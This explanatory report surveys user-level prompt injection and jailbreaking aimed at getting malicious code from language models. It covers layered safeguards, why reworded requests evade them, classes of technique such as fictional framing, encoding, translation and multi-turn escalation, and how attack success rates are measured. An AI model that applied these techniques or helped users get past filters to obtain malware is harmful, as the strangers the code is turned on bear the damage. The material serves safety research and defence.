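# Prompt injection to elicit malicious code: reported success rates and the defences against it

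## What is user-level prompt injection, and what is it trying to get past?

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to other text, called the prompt. In most products, the prompt combines text from the company that built the product and text from the user. The company writes standing instructions, called the system prompt, which set out the model's job and the subjects it must avoid. The user then types a message. User-level prompt injection is wording in that message meant to make the model set aside its instructions or its safety rules. Some people use it to get malicious code. For example, a chatbot that would ordinarily decline to write spyware writes it after the user rewords the request.

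### One stream of text

The user's words can compete with the company's because both reach the model in the same form. Software around the model joins the system prompt, the user's message, the earlier conversation and any documents or tool results into a single sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model works on. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a software vendor's guide to a well-known list of risks, explains that nothing enforces a boundary of trust between those parts. Special markers show where the user's turn begins, and developers train models to give the system prompt more weight. But the markers are tokens too, and the training makes a model more likely to favour the system prompt without guaranteeing that it will. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* cites Morgan Foster, one of the company's engineers, who counts a model's inability to tell reliably who is talking among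 the main causes of prompt injection.

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). His example was a translation service, which a developer could build by adding the user's text to one sentence of instructions. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had shown that when the text to be translated contained an instruction, GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model, followed it instead of translating the text.

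Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old flaw in websites. If a site builds a database command by pasting in text that a visitor typed, such as a username, the visitor can type something that the database will run as a command. Parameterized queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the text can't become part of the command. Willison hoped language models could similarly take instructions in one field and untrusted text in another, but this has not worked out. One variant of GPT-3 already took instructions and input separately, and injections placed in the input still succeeded. By April 2023 Willison had added a note calling the idea extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

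The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026) is a nonprofit whose ranked lists of security risks many auditors and corporate buyers treat as a baseline. Prompt injection is first on its current list for language-model applications, published in August 2026. According to Respan, OWASP's entry on prompt injection still offers no clean equivalent to a parameterized query.

### Who writes the text, and who is harmed

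In direct injection, the user writes the injected text. FireTail's *Prompt Injection* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who instructs a chatbot to bypass its security guidelines and share confidential information. This attack harms the company that runs the chatbot, or whoever the information belongs to.

In indirect injection, a third party plants instructions where a model is likely to read them, such as in a web page, an email or a file. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* describes a forum post containing instructions addressed to language models. When someone later asks a model to summarise the discussion, the summary sends them to a phishing page. The victim is the user, who typed nothing improper and never saw the instructions. Images and audio can also carry such instructions.

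A request for malicious code belongs with direct injection, although the harm lands elsewhere. The user gets what they wanted. The operator of the chatbot has had a rule broken and may suffer some embarrassment. The real victim is whoever the user later turns the software on, a stranger to the whole conversation, and so neither party to the exchange has much reason to report it. (Planted instructions could also steer a coding assistant into writing a back door. There the user is the target and did not ask for the harmful code, which makes it a different problem with different defences.)

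### The quarrel over "injection" and "jailbreak"

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to do something its developer has trained or configured it to refuse. Researchers disagree about whether this counts as prompt injection, and this long-standing disagreement has made much of the literature confusing.

Willison made the term "prompt injection" popular, but others noticed the flaw before him. Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported it to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection", and a Twitter user wrote of a "prompt-injection attack" the same month. In a November 2023 interview, reproduced in his series *Prompt injection* (2025), Willison describes prompt injection as an attack on applications built on language models, and expressly not on the models themselves. The maxime.sh blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* records his test for prompt injection: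 a trusted prompt from the developer must have been joined with untrusted text from somebody else. On this account, jailbreaking is an attempt to subvert the safety filters inside the model.

By March 2024 he was complaining, in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024), that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. He had already persuaded at least one specialist, Sander Schulhoff, who wrote about the question for the teaching site Learn Prompting in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* (2024). Schulhoff had always thought of jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection until a conversation on X changed his mind.

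Some sources still use "prompt injection" broadly enough to include jailbreaking. *Experimental Evaluation of Non-Natural Language Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs*, by Nguyen, Kumar and colleagues, treats the terms as synonyms, introducing prompt injection as "also known as jailbreak attack". OWASP splits injection into direct and indirect, and its 2026 entry, as Respan reports it, treats a jailbreak as one kind of direct injection, whose goal is to make the model violate its safety protocols. This fits OWASP's broad definition of injection, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) gives as input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, also files jailbreaking under prompt injection, according to Pillar Security's *The terminology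 problem causing security teams real risks*. Pillar grants that the grouping has some logic, since both kinds of attack work through crafted input, but objects that it hides differences that matter when choosing a defence.

Some practitioners have instead narrowed the term. In an October 2025 post about the risks of OpenAI's browser, the company's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, described prompt injections as malicious instructions that attackers hide in websites, emails and other sources, which covers only indirect injection. The paper by Nguyen and colleagues uses the same term for attacks whose attackers and victims differ from those Stuckey describes.

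In a comment on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, Willison attributed the drift to new terms ending up with whatever meaning people first guess. People who know SQL injection, he wrote, take "prompt injection" to mean joining trusted and untrusted text, while everyone else takes it to mean "injecting bad prompts into a model", which is roughly what he would call jailbreaking.

His distinction is the better one for an engineer deciding what to repair, because it separates a design fault, such as a translation service that obeys the text it should translate, from a fault in safety training, such as a model that writes spyware on request. But the test gives odd results when applied to requests for malicious code. A commercial chatbot normally joins a system prompt to the user's message, which meets the condition for injection even though the user may not care about the system prompt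 and may be working entirely against the training. The same words typed into a downloaded model with an empty system prompt would be only a jailbreak. The distinction hardly matters for whether the user gets the code.

From here on, this report therefore uses OWASP's definitions. "User-level" or "direct" prompt injection is text a user types to make a model set aside its instructions or safety rules, and a jailbreak is the result the user wants. The report always labels indirect injection as "indirect".

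OWASP's ranking and incident count are a poor guide to how often people obtain malicious code. Its prompt injection category covers leaked emails and hijacked assistants as well as jailbreaks, and a user who quietly gets a working virus out of a chatbot would rarely show up in a vulnerability database. For the 2026 edition, OWASP collected 7,714 real incidents and classified the 6,639 that had enough detail. Ranked by those incidents alone, prompt injection would fall out of the top ten, but it holds first place because practitioners' votes carry three quarters of the weight. OWASP's explanation, which may well be right, is that security teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database.

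### The layers between the request and the code

A user might ask a hosted chatbot, one that runs on the provider's own servers, for a keylogger, a program that secretly records what somebody types. Providers differ in which safeguards they run, but the request may face up to four. The term "content filter" can refer to any mechanism that blocks a request or an answer, whether inside the model or alongside it.

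The message first goes through an input classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that labels the request as allowed or not before the main model answers. WithSecure's *LLM prompt injection defence canvas* (2024), a security firm's one-page chart, places classifiers trained to spot adversarial prompts at this stage, along with searches for messages that resemble known attacks and blocks on the best-known ones. It also suggests an allow-list, under which the application accepts only the kinds of request it exists to serve. An allow-list suits a billing assistant much better than a general chatbot, whose users may legitimately ask for almost any program.

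If the classifier lets the message through, the main model reads it together with the system prompt, which may forbid the subject. The developer has also put the model through refusal training, which uses examples and feedback to make it decline harmful requests. Jailbreaking, as Willison defines it, attacks this layer. The same network would write either the keylogger or the refusal, and which one it writes depends on all the preceding text, so phrasing can matter a great deal.

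Next, an output classifier inspects what the model wrote; WithSecure's chart shows a check for harmful completions at this stage. If a user gets a request for a keylogger past the input check by disguising it as something innocent, a classifier that reads code may still recognise the result, because the code still has to record keystrokes.

The last defence is account monitoring, in which the provider looks for signs of misuse across many conversations and can suspend the accounts behind them. Commenting on Stuckey's post, Willison pointed out that because OpenAI's system is centralized, it can monitor its entire user base for new attack patterns, which should leave a successful attack only a short time to work. He was discussing hidden instructions aimed at a browser agent, but a provider can also monitor for users who keep asking for malware. Monitoring often catches misuse only after the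 model has produced the code, which the user still has after the account is closed.

An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, has far fewer defences. The input classifier, output classifier and account monitoring are part of the provider's service and don't come with the download. Refusal training does, because it is part of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. But anyone who has the weights can train them further, and Respan notes that OWASP's 2026 list includes the use of such fine-tuning to remove safety behaviour. The person running the model also writes the system prompt, or leaves it blank. A company that offers a downloaded model to its customers can add its own classifiers, but someone running the model to get a keylogger written has no reason to.

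All of this affects the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts judged to have obtained the forbidden output. Sending requests to a bare model tests little besides its refusal training, while typing the same requests into a finished product also tests everything the company has placed around the model. Two researchers can therefore report quite different rates for what looks like the same system.

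### Malicious code and insecure code

From here on, "malicious code" means software that someone requests in order to cause harm. The definition depends on purpose because the program alone often doesn't show whether harm is intended. For example, an administrator may run a keylogger on a test machine with everyone's consent. A classifier receives only the words of the request, which can leave the purpose unclear, especially in dual-use requests such as those about Wi-Fi security.

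The definition also requires that the request be for software. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026), a systematic review of thirteen published sets of test requests, separates requests to explain how a keylogger works from requests to write one. In an unpublished companion study by Young and Moody, thirteen models specialised for programming refused nearly all the requests for harmful explanations but complied noticeably more often when the matching request was for a program. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across the models. A refusal rate that combines the two kinds of request may well make a coding model's malware problem look smaller than it is.

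Insecure code differs from malicious code because it can be written without any harmful intent. For example, a student might ask for a login page and get one that pastes the username straight into a database command, leaving it open to SQL injection. There was nothing in the request to refuse. Tests for insecure code give models ordinary programming tasks and check the results for exploitable bugs. Tests for malicious code start with a harmful request and record whether the model refuses. A model could do perfectly on either test and badly on the other.

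Much published work does not distinguish between refusing malicious requests and avoiding vulnerable code. Young and Moody found that a substantial fraction of "code security" benchmarks measure accidental bugs, and they excluded CodeSecEval, SecRepoBench, RealSec-bench and ProSec from their review for that reason. The distinction is not always easy to make. When they read the candidate papers in full, they disagreed only over which of the two a set of prompts tested. OWASP's 2026 list treats the subjects separately, with prompt injection in first place and insecure code from AI assistants in tenth, under "Improper Output Handling".

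## Why can a reworded request pass a filter that blocks the plain one?

Developers cannot define harm for a chatbot in a way that covers every possible sentence. Refusal training and safety classifiers both depend on examples, and rewording a request can make it very different from all of them without changing its substance.

### Helpfulness, safety and the reach of training

The best-known explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed that safety training fails in two ways: competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

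Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but they become competing objectives when a user words a request so that refusing it would mean disobeying an instruction that looks harmless in itself. The chatbot may then answer instead of refusing.

Mismatched generalization occurs because safety training covers much less than pretraining. In pretraining, a model learns from a vast range of text, including many languages, formats and styles. It can therefore understand requests in forms that it never learned to refuse.

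Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on 32 harmful prompts taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, and labelled the answers by hand. When they asked plainly, GPT-4 gave a forbidden answer to one of the 32. When they added style rules that made a refusal hard to phrase, it answered eight. When they reversed the rules to make a refusal easy to phrase, it answered none. This is good evidence for competing objectives, because both versions were long and odd, so oddness alone can't explain the difference.

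To test mismatched generalization, Wei and colleagues put the prompts into a text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, mostly failed to understand them and gave only one forbidden answer. GPT-4 could read the encoding and gave eleven. Because the more capable model was less safe in this test, they concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem by itself. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play prompt, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but this protection was narrow, since at least one other method worked for each of the 32 requests.

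These models are long out of date, and the counts are useful only for comparing one wording with another. The two causes also overlap. Wei and colleagues classify some unusual formatting demands as competing objectives and others as mismatched generalization, but it isn't obvious that a model treats them differently. They couldn't look inside GPT-4 or Claude to check. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the pair a "prominent hypothesis" and described the reasons for failure as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) took the same two causes as its starting point.

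Su, Kempe and Ullrich, in *Mission Impossible*, also give a theoretical reason to think the weakness is inherent in the training method. They derive that, within their framework, safety training based on human ratings of answers cannot rule out jailbreaks. Because they count even a single unintended answer as a jailbreak, the result does not show how common jailbreaks should be.

### What a filter cannot see

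Even a perfectly trained filter would lack some of the information it needs, because a request need not reveal what the user intends. In *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave nine models working as coding agents about 2,200 requests for malicious cyber activity that never state a harmful purpose. Checking each step an agent took caught significantly more harmful cases than relying on the agent to refuse the prompt, although some still got through. This is consistent with the harm being visible in the consequences of the work but hardly at all in the wording of the request. Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Code*, also found that requests without openly malicious words succeed more often.

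A filter that relies on wording can also block honest defenders who use alarming words, while letting through attackers who avoid them. Scale Labs, a research group at the data company Scale, studied refusals of legitimate security workers and found that saying the work was authorised made refusals more likely. It called for a move from "lexical heuristics" to reasoning about intent.

A filter may also check too little of the conversation. A classifier that examines one message at a time can pass every part of a request that would be plainly malicious as a whole. The main model receives the earlier messages, so it could detect the malicious request, but it doesn't always do so. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) describes a test set that divides malicious tasks across several turns and exposes how brittle single-turn refusal is. That result shows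 that the weakness exists, but not which layer of a commercial product would miss the request.

Finally, the classifier may not be capable enough to understand a reworded request. Providers generally want it to be small, because it has to check every message quickly and cheaply. Wei and colleagues pointed out that a filter can't flag a request written in an encoding it can't decode, and argued that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect.

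*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence on this question. It compares a detector built from a chat model's internal signals with Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. On persuasive rewordings that had succeeded against the chat model Qwen2, the detector was right 75 percent of the time and Llama Guard 3 only 17.8 percent. The model that answered these requests therefore already contained the information needed to block most of them. Llama Guard 3 has eight billion parameters, which is not especially small for this kind of research, so its training may matter more here than its size. Persuasion was one of the detector's best cases, and the two were often closer on other kinds of prompt.

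### The main classes of technique

Public accounts of jailbreaks mostly describe a few broad classes, each of which exploits one or more of these weaknesses. Fictional framing places the request inside a story or a role, so that answering it looks like following a creative instruction. A user claiming authority says they are entitled to the answer, which the filter usually cannot check. Disguised wording replaces or encodes the revealing terms so that the request no longer resembles those in the safety training. Gradual escalation spreads the request over a conversation in which each message looks acceptable. Translation puts the request into a language that the model understands but that its safety training covered thinly.

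Users can combine these methods. In the 2023 tests by Wei and colleagues, most simple methods worked on a minority of prompts, while the best combinations worked on nearly all. Training a model against one class of method at a time therefore leaves many combinations uncovered.

### What happens inside the model

Researchers can check parts of this account in open-weight models, where they can read the activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes text. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined thirteen open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They averaged the activations for harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones, which gave a direction, a particular pattern across the numbers. Erasing this pattern stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. If refusal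 depends on this one pattern, a model will answer any request whose wording fails to produce it, whatever the subject.

Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harm and refusal separately, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Activations at the last word of the user's request grouped by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to comply. Activations at the end of the whole prompt, after the closing markers, grouped by whether the model would refuse. The researchers also asked models whether harmless requests could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harm direction changed the answer from no to yes, while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at no.

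Different rewordings seem to interfere with different signals in the model. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured a harm signal and a refusal signal in Llama-3.1-8B during successful jailbreaks. Persona framing left the harm signal high and suppressed the refusal signal, which fits competing objectives. Rewording the request suppressed the harm signal, and disguising it as code suppressed both, which looks more like mismatched generalization. However, the reworded requests also raised the refusal signal and the model still answered them, which is hard to explain with any simple account.

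Chua and colleagues also found that the harm signal returned while the model was writing its answer, strongly after persona framing and rewording and more weakly after code disguise. By then the model had begun to comply. The signal's return may help explain why a check on the output can catch what every earlier check missed.

Researchers can observe the competition between answering and refusing fairly directly. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave two small models hazardous questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, both as open questions and as multiple choice. Llama-3.1-8B almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even when it had refused the open version in most of ten trials. The probability of a refusal built up gradually through the layers when the question was open, but the instruction to answer with a letter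 made the model settle on one partway through, and no refusal formed.

Epifantsev and colleagues then disabled the ten attention heads (components of the network) that contributed most to selecting the letter. The probability of starting a refusal rose from under 1 percent to about 5 percent, while disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. So the competition is real, but those heads account for only a small part of it. The effect was even weaker in the other model, Qwen3-8B.

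Later work suggests that a single direction accounts for much of the refusal behaviour in many models, but not all of it. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing one direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68 to 20 percent, and that direction was much the same across different tasks. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, cites Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each produce refusal.

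### Why code is a special case

The most direct evidence that code is different is Young and Moody's companion benchmark, in which coding models refused requests for harmful explanations more often than requests for the matching programs. The benchmark was unpublished when they cited it in May 2026 and does not appear to have come out by early December, so other researchers can't yet check which models it covers or how the answers were judged.

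The benchmark's 388 requests for knowledge all come from AdvBench, a widely reused 2023 collection. Developers have had years to train models against it, which could make models refuse these requests more often. Young and Moody planned to compare the knowledge requests with code requests from the same collection, which should reduce the problem.

Young and Moody suggest that the two kinds of request "plausibly trigger distinct refusal pathways", but they have not published a test of this. Their second collection, in *Code as a Weapon* (2026), shows only that AI judges can draw the distinction consistently. Two panels of AI judges, with one model in common, gave the same label to 94 percent of the 3,133 prompts they both read, but they could agree this often even if the distinction made no difference to how a model behaves.

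Mismatched generalization is a likely explanation, because developers have concentrated refusal training on conversation. In a related experiment that supports this explanation, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026, *Behavior Beyond Text*) gave five open-weight models matched requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, both in chat and with software tools available. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, between 10 and 52 percent led to an unsafe tool call in the version with tools. Qwen3-14B refused three quarters of the harmful requests in chat and had the largest gap between the two settings.

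The refusal signal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models. Gupta and colleagues restored it to its chat level, but this removed only 13 to 34 percent of the unsafe calls in four models. It removed 90 percent in the fifth, Gemma, almost always because the model stopped calling tools at all. The versions with tools also used different wording, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the tools. It does show that a refusal learned for one kind of output may not carry over to another, and a program is a different kind of output from an explanation.

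Programming also strengthens a model's tendency to help. Much ordinary coding work consists of completing or translating existing code, and a malicious request can take the same form. Young and Moody report that eleven models refused an average of 28.71 percent of the 473 malicious-code prompts in RMCBench, but only 11.52 percent of those that asked them to complete or translate existing code. This result doesn't separate the effect of competing objectives from that of gaps in training, because the existing code both sets a clear task and changes the form of the input.

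However, RedCode, a test of coding agents also covered in Young and Moody's review, found that agents refused risky operations less often when the request described them in ordinary language than when it spelled them out in code. RedCode varied the form of the request, while the unpublished benchmark varied the output the user asked for. Including code in a request can make the danger easier to recognise, even if models are less likely to refuse when asked to write code.

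## How is a success rate measured?

The attack success rate, or ASR, is a fraction, but studies differ in what they put on the top and the bottom. In the most common version, a researcher collects a set of forbidden requests, tries each one on the model up to a fixed number of times, and counts a request as a success if any of the answers passes the judge:

ASR = requests with at least one successful answer ÷ requests tested

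Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name "attack success rate" (ASR) is misleading, because it is the share of an attacker's goals that are achieved, not the share of attacks that succeed. Other researchers divide successful answers by all answers, which gives a rate per try. Studies of malicious code often report a refusal rate instead. Subtracting a refusal rate from 100 percent gives an ASR only if the model had one try at each request and the researchers counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success.

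### Which requests, and how many tries

Researchers can inflate the rate by including requests that a model has no reason to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 "harmful" requests from a jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues. Models in that study had answered between 31 and 52 percent of the requests without any jailbreak. Ten of the requests concerned political activities. OpenAI's rules clearly prohibited answering one of them and plainly allowed answering two, while the other seven were borderline. A malicious-code test has the same problem if it includes dual-use requests that a model may properly answer.

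The number of tries can matter even more. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same request may get a refusal the first time and a program the second. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose a researcher makes ten tries and each has a 40 percent chance of success, which is the per-try rate. All ten fail with probability 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent, so the chance of at least one success is 99.4 percent. The researcher could also require at least five successes in ten, the rule in a study of ChatGPT and Gemini that the next section covers. The chance of meeting that rule is 36.7 percent. Researchers could therefore report very different success rates for the same model, depending on which measure they use.

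This calculation assumes that all the requests are equally hard. If the model always answers 40 percent of the requests and never answers the others, extra tries change nothing:

| What the researcher counts | Every request succeeds on 40% of tries | 40% of requests always succeed, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|
| Successful tries | 40% | 40% |
| Requests with at least one success in ten | 99.4% | 40% |
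| Requests with at least five successes in ten | 36.7% | 40% |

Real models fall in between, and their settings affect where. Chouldechova and colleagues tested Llama 2 on 100 requests under 49 settings, drawing 49 answers to each request under each setting. The per-try success rate stayed at about 20 percent under nearly all the settings, but the share of requests with at least one success rose as the settings made the answers more random. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a single try, while others went from practically no chance to a small one, which is often enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

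Comparisons between jailbreaks often ignore the number of tries each method gets. Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their method succeeded on 89 percent of requests and a rival method on 31 percent, but they tried their method 392 times on each request and the rival method once. Even a request with a 1 percent chance of succeeding on each try has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

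Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, reversed the ranking of two jailbreak methods by changing the number and arrangement of tries. In their first test on Vicuna, a small open-weight model, a rewording method scored 64 percent with up to 25 answers per request, while a fictional framing scored 32 percent with one. When both were allowed up to five answers, the rewording method scored 16 percent and the fictional framing 66 percent. The rewording method also went from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

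Some of a jailbreak's apparent success may come from repetition rather than its wording. When Llama 2 answered 50 plain requests once each, none of the judges used by Nguyen and colleagues counted any successes. When it answered each request 100 times, a model acting as judge found at least one success for half the requests, and one author, reading the answers informally, put the figure at about 42 percent. A jailbreak's success rate over many tries therefore means little without the plain request's rate over the same number of tries.

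In a multi-turn test, the tester continues the conversation after the model's first answer, so one recorded try may include several chances to succeed. This affects the comparison of single-turn and multi-turn results given later with the figures for current models.

### What counts as success

The weakest definition of success counts any response that isn't a refusal. A stricter one requires the answer to be relevant and useful to the person asking. For malicious code, the strictest definition requires a program that runs. Saha and colleagues' test set has separate scores for whether the agent complied, whether the answer does what was requested, whether the code is valid and whether it runs.

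The weakest definition was still common in 2024. Souly, Lu and colleagues showed how misleading it could be in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). They tried to reproduce a reported 43 percent success rate against GPT-4 for a jailbreak that translated requests into Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 answered, but most of its answers were vacuous or incoherent.

Their replacement, StrongREJECT, is a set of 313 forbidden requests with a scoring method. A language model reads each answer, decides whether it is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

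score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, so a refusal always gets an overall score of zero. An answer that is neither specific nor convincing also scores zero, even if the model did not refuse.

Souly and colleagues then explained that a model willing to answer a harmful request may still not give a useful answer, because the wording that gets past its training often makes its answers worse. They tested this on Dolphin, a model that its developers had trained to drop its safety behaviour, so that refusals would not affect the result. The jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in ordinary models tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers. They also used the same jailbreaks to ask GPT-4o harmless exam questions, and again those that best prevented refusals tended to lower its marks. A user who wants malware needs a jailbreak that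 leaves the model's programming ability intact, and counting non-refusals doesn't measure that ability.

GPT-4o was not safe from jailbreaks. Souly and colleagues tried 37 of them, and choosing the best one for each request gave an average score of 0.95 out of 1. Their method scores how specific and convincing a response is, so it can give a high score to code that doesn't run.

### Keyword lists and human readers

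The simplest method is to search each answer for phrases that usually appear in refusals and count it as a success if it contains none. Nonsense, answers to a different question and refusals phrased in an unexpected way therefore also count as successes. The method can also miss a real success when a model apologises and then writes the program anyway.

Nguyen and colleagues found an extreme gap between scoring methods when they translated requests into languages that the models handled poorly. Keyword matching counted 144 successes in 150 cases, or 96 percent. A language model using StrongREJECT's criteria counted four, or 2.7 percent. The researchers read 50 of the answers from Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

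Souly and colleagues measured this kind of error by comparing each method's scores with human ratings. They used the median rating from five labellers for each of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching scored answers 0.484 higher than the labellers did on average, while StrongREJECT's version scored them only 0.012 higher. Keyword matching also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, and its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the labellers'.

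Researchers usually check other judges against human readers, but human readers are slow and expensive. Souly and colleagues spent their whole labelling budget of $2,500 on those 1,361 answers, whereas StrongREJECT could score a dozen jailbreaks on all 313 requests for less than a dollar.

Human labellers also need a definition of success, and studies define it differently. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) judged whether the model had tried to comply, so they could mark malicious code as harmful even if it would not run. Souly and colleagues wanted to know how useful an answer would be to an attacker. A keylogger that does not run could therefore count as a clear success in the first study and as nearly worthless in the second, even if both sets of labellers applied their definitions correctly.

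### Model judges and panels

Most large studies now use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. The model can detect evasive or irrelevant answers that a keyword list would miss, but its accuracy depends on the text it judges.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four model judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from four open-weight models under several kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were often right only slightly more than half the time, about as often as guessing would be. One judge, the HarmBench classifier, was right on 45 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain requests and 58 percent of Gemma-27B's.

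These figures make the judges look worse than they would in an ordinary test. The researchers sent people only the answers that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals that almost any judge gets right. The result is still a serious warning about the answers that produce a high ASR. By the study's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful, or about 22 percent. (The printed percentages are the other way round, but the study also reports that labels became rarer as the harm rating rose, which fits the counts.)

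False alarms build up over many tries, just as real successes do. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a hundred. If a researcher makes 100 independent tries at each request and counts the request as a success when any answer is flagged, a model that never complies will have a measured ASR of about 63 percent. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that relied on very many tries had the highest reported ASR, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for false alarms.

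Judges can also miss successful attacks. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing only the style of the answers could raise the share of harmful ones that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. Some judges passed every harmful answer as safe when the answers were altered to deceive them. A low ASR may therefore reflect a judge that is easily fooled.

Different judges make different types of error. *MultiBreak* (2026), a multi-turn test, found that Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe. A GPT judge made this mistake much less often, but agreed poorly with people on answers from DeepSeek and Qwen3. For malicious code, the developers of the MalwareBench test set compared model judges with expert labels on 300 answers. According to Young and Moody's review, GPT-4o agreed with the experts about 80 percent of the time and GPT-4o-mini about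 67 percent. Switching judges could easily change a reported success rate by more than the difference between two tested models.

Taking a majority vote among several judges reduces the effect of mistakes that only one judge makes, but does little about mistakes they share. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous about some kinds of request and still consistently disagreed with people, and averaging their scores did not solve the problem. Safety filters can also block requests to the judges. When Young and Moody asked five models to sort 6,675 prompts into requests for code and requests for knowledge, one model's provider blocked 123 of them. The other four models supplied enough votes, but a study using only the blocked model would have had no label for those prompts.

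### What kappa adds

Two judges can agree often by accident. If nearly every answer in a test is a refusal, two judges who simply write "refusal" every time will agree perfectly without reading anything. Kappa is a statistic that corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) ÷ (1 − Pe)

Here Po is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and Pe is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each label appears. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa is used for two judges, and Fleiss' kappa for larger panels.

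*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports 85.2 percent agreement but a kappa of only 0.24 for its check on whether answers were coherent. Almost all the answers were coherent, and these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 80 percent agreement. The paper's main judge of attack success agreed with people on 94.8 percent of 97 answers, with a kappa of 0.90, because the labels were more evenly divided. In all five of its errors, the judge counted a safe answer as a success, so a judge with a very good kappa can still overstate the ASR.

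Kappa stops being useful when almost every label is the same. Young and Moody's five judges agreed 98.9 percent of the time that the prompts in MalwareBench asked for code, yet kappa was −0.006, because the agreement expected by chance was so close to 100 percent that the formula's denominator was almost zero. An earlier panel had given all 320 prompts the same label, and Young and Moody reported a kappa of 1.000, although the formula then divides zero by zero. Reporting raw agreement beside kappa avoids most of the confusion. Both panels labelled what the prompts asked for, so their agreement doesn't measure how reliably anyone identifies a refusal.

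### Sampling error

Even with a perfect judge, the measured success rate is uncertain because a test uses only a sample of possible requests. If 15 of 40 requests succeed, the measured rate is 37.5 percent. Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 24 to 53 percent. If the test were repeated many times, about 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. A second model with 20 successes out of 40 would have an interval of about 35 to 65 percent, so the test would be too small to show which model is safer.

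Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many requests. Souly and colleagues calculated that with their 313 requests, an average score would fall within about 0.05 of the true value with 90 percent confidence, even in the worst case.

The requests also have to be reasonably independent. Ten tries at each of 40 requests produce 400 answers, but the interval for the wider population of requests should reflect a sample of 40. The same applies to prompt collections that contain many versions of the same request. MalwareBench's 3,520 prompts come from applying eleven jailbreaks to 320 original requests, so treating them all as independent would make the interval much too narrow.

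### What the malicious-code tests report

Young and Moody's systematic review of May 2026 examined how malicious-code tests handle these choices. They searched five scholarly databases and search engines and followed up about 190 references from the papers they found, which gave roughly 370 records, about 150 after removing duplicates. They read 30 in full and kept thirteen prompt corpora, which are sets of requests used to test whether coding models or agents refuse to produce malicious software.

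They argue that the search was close to complete because following references turned up very little new. However, they learned of one of the thirteen, ASTRA, only when its lead author emailed them after the search had finished, so they may have missed others.

The thirteen corpora range from 100 to 12,662 prompts, but size is a poor guide to how much each one tests. The smallest, JailbreakBench, has only about ten prompts on malware and hacking, and language models wrote the prompts in the largest, CySecBench. Only MOCHA is built around conversations that spread a malicious task over several turns.

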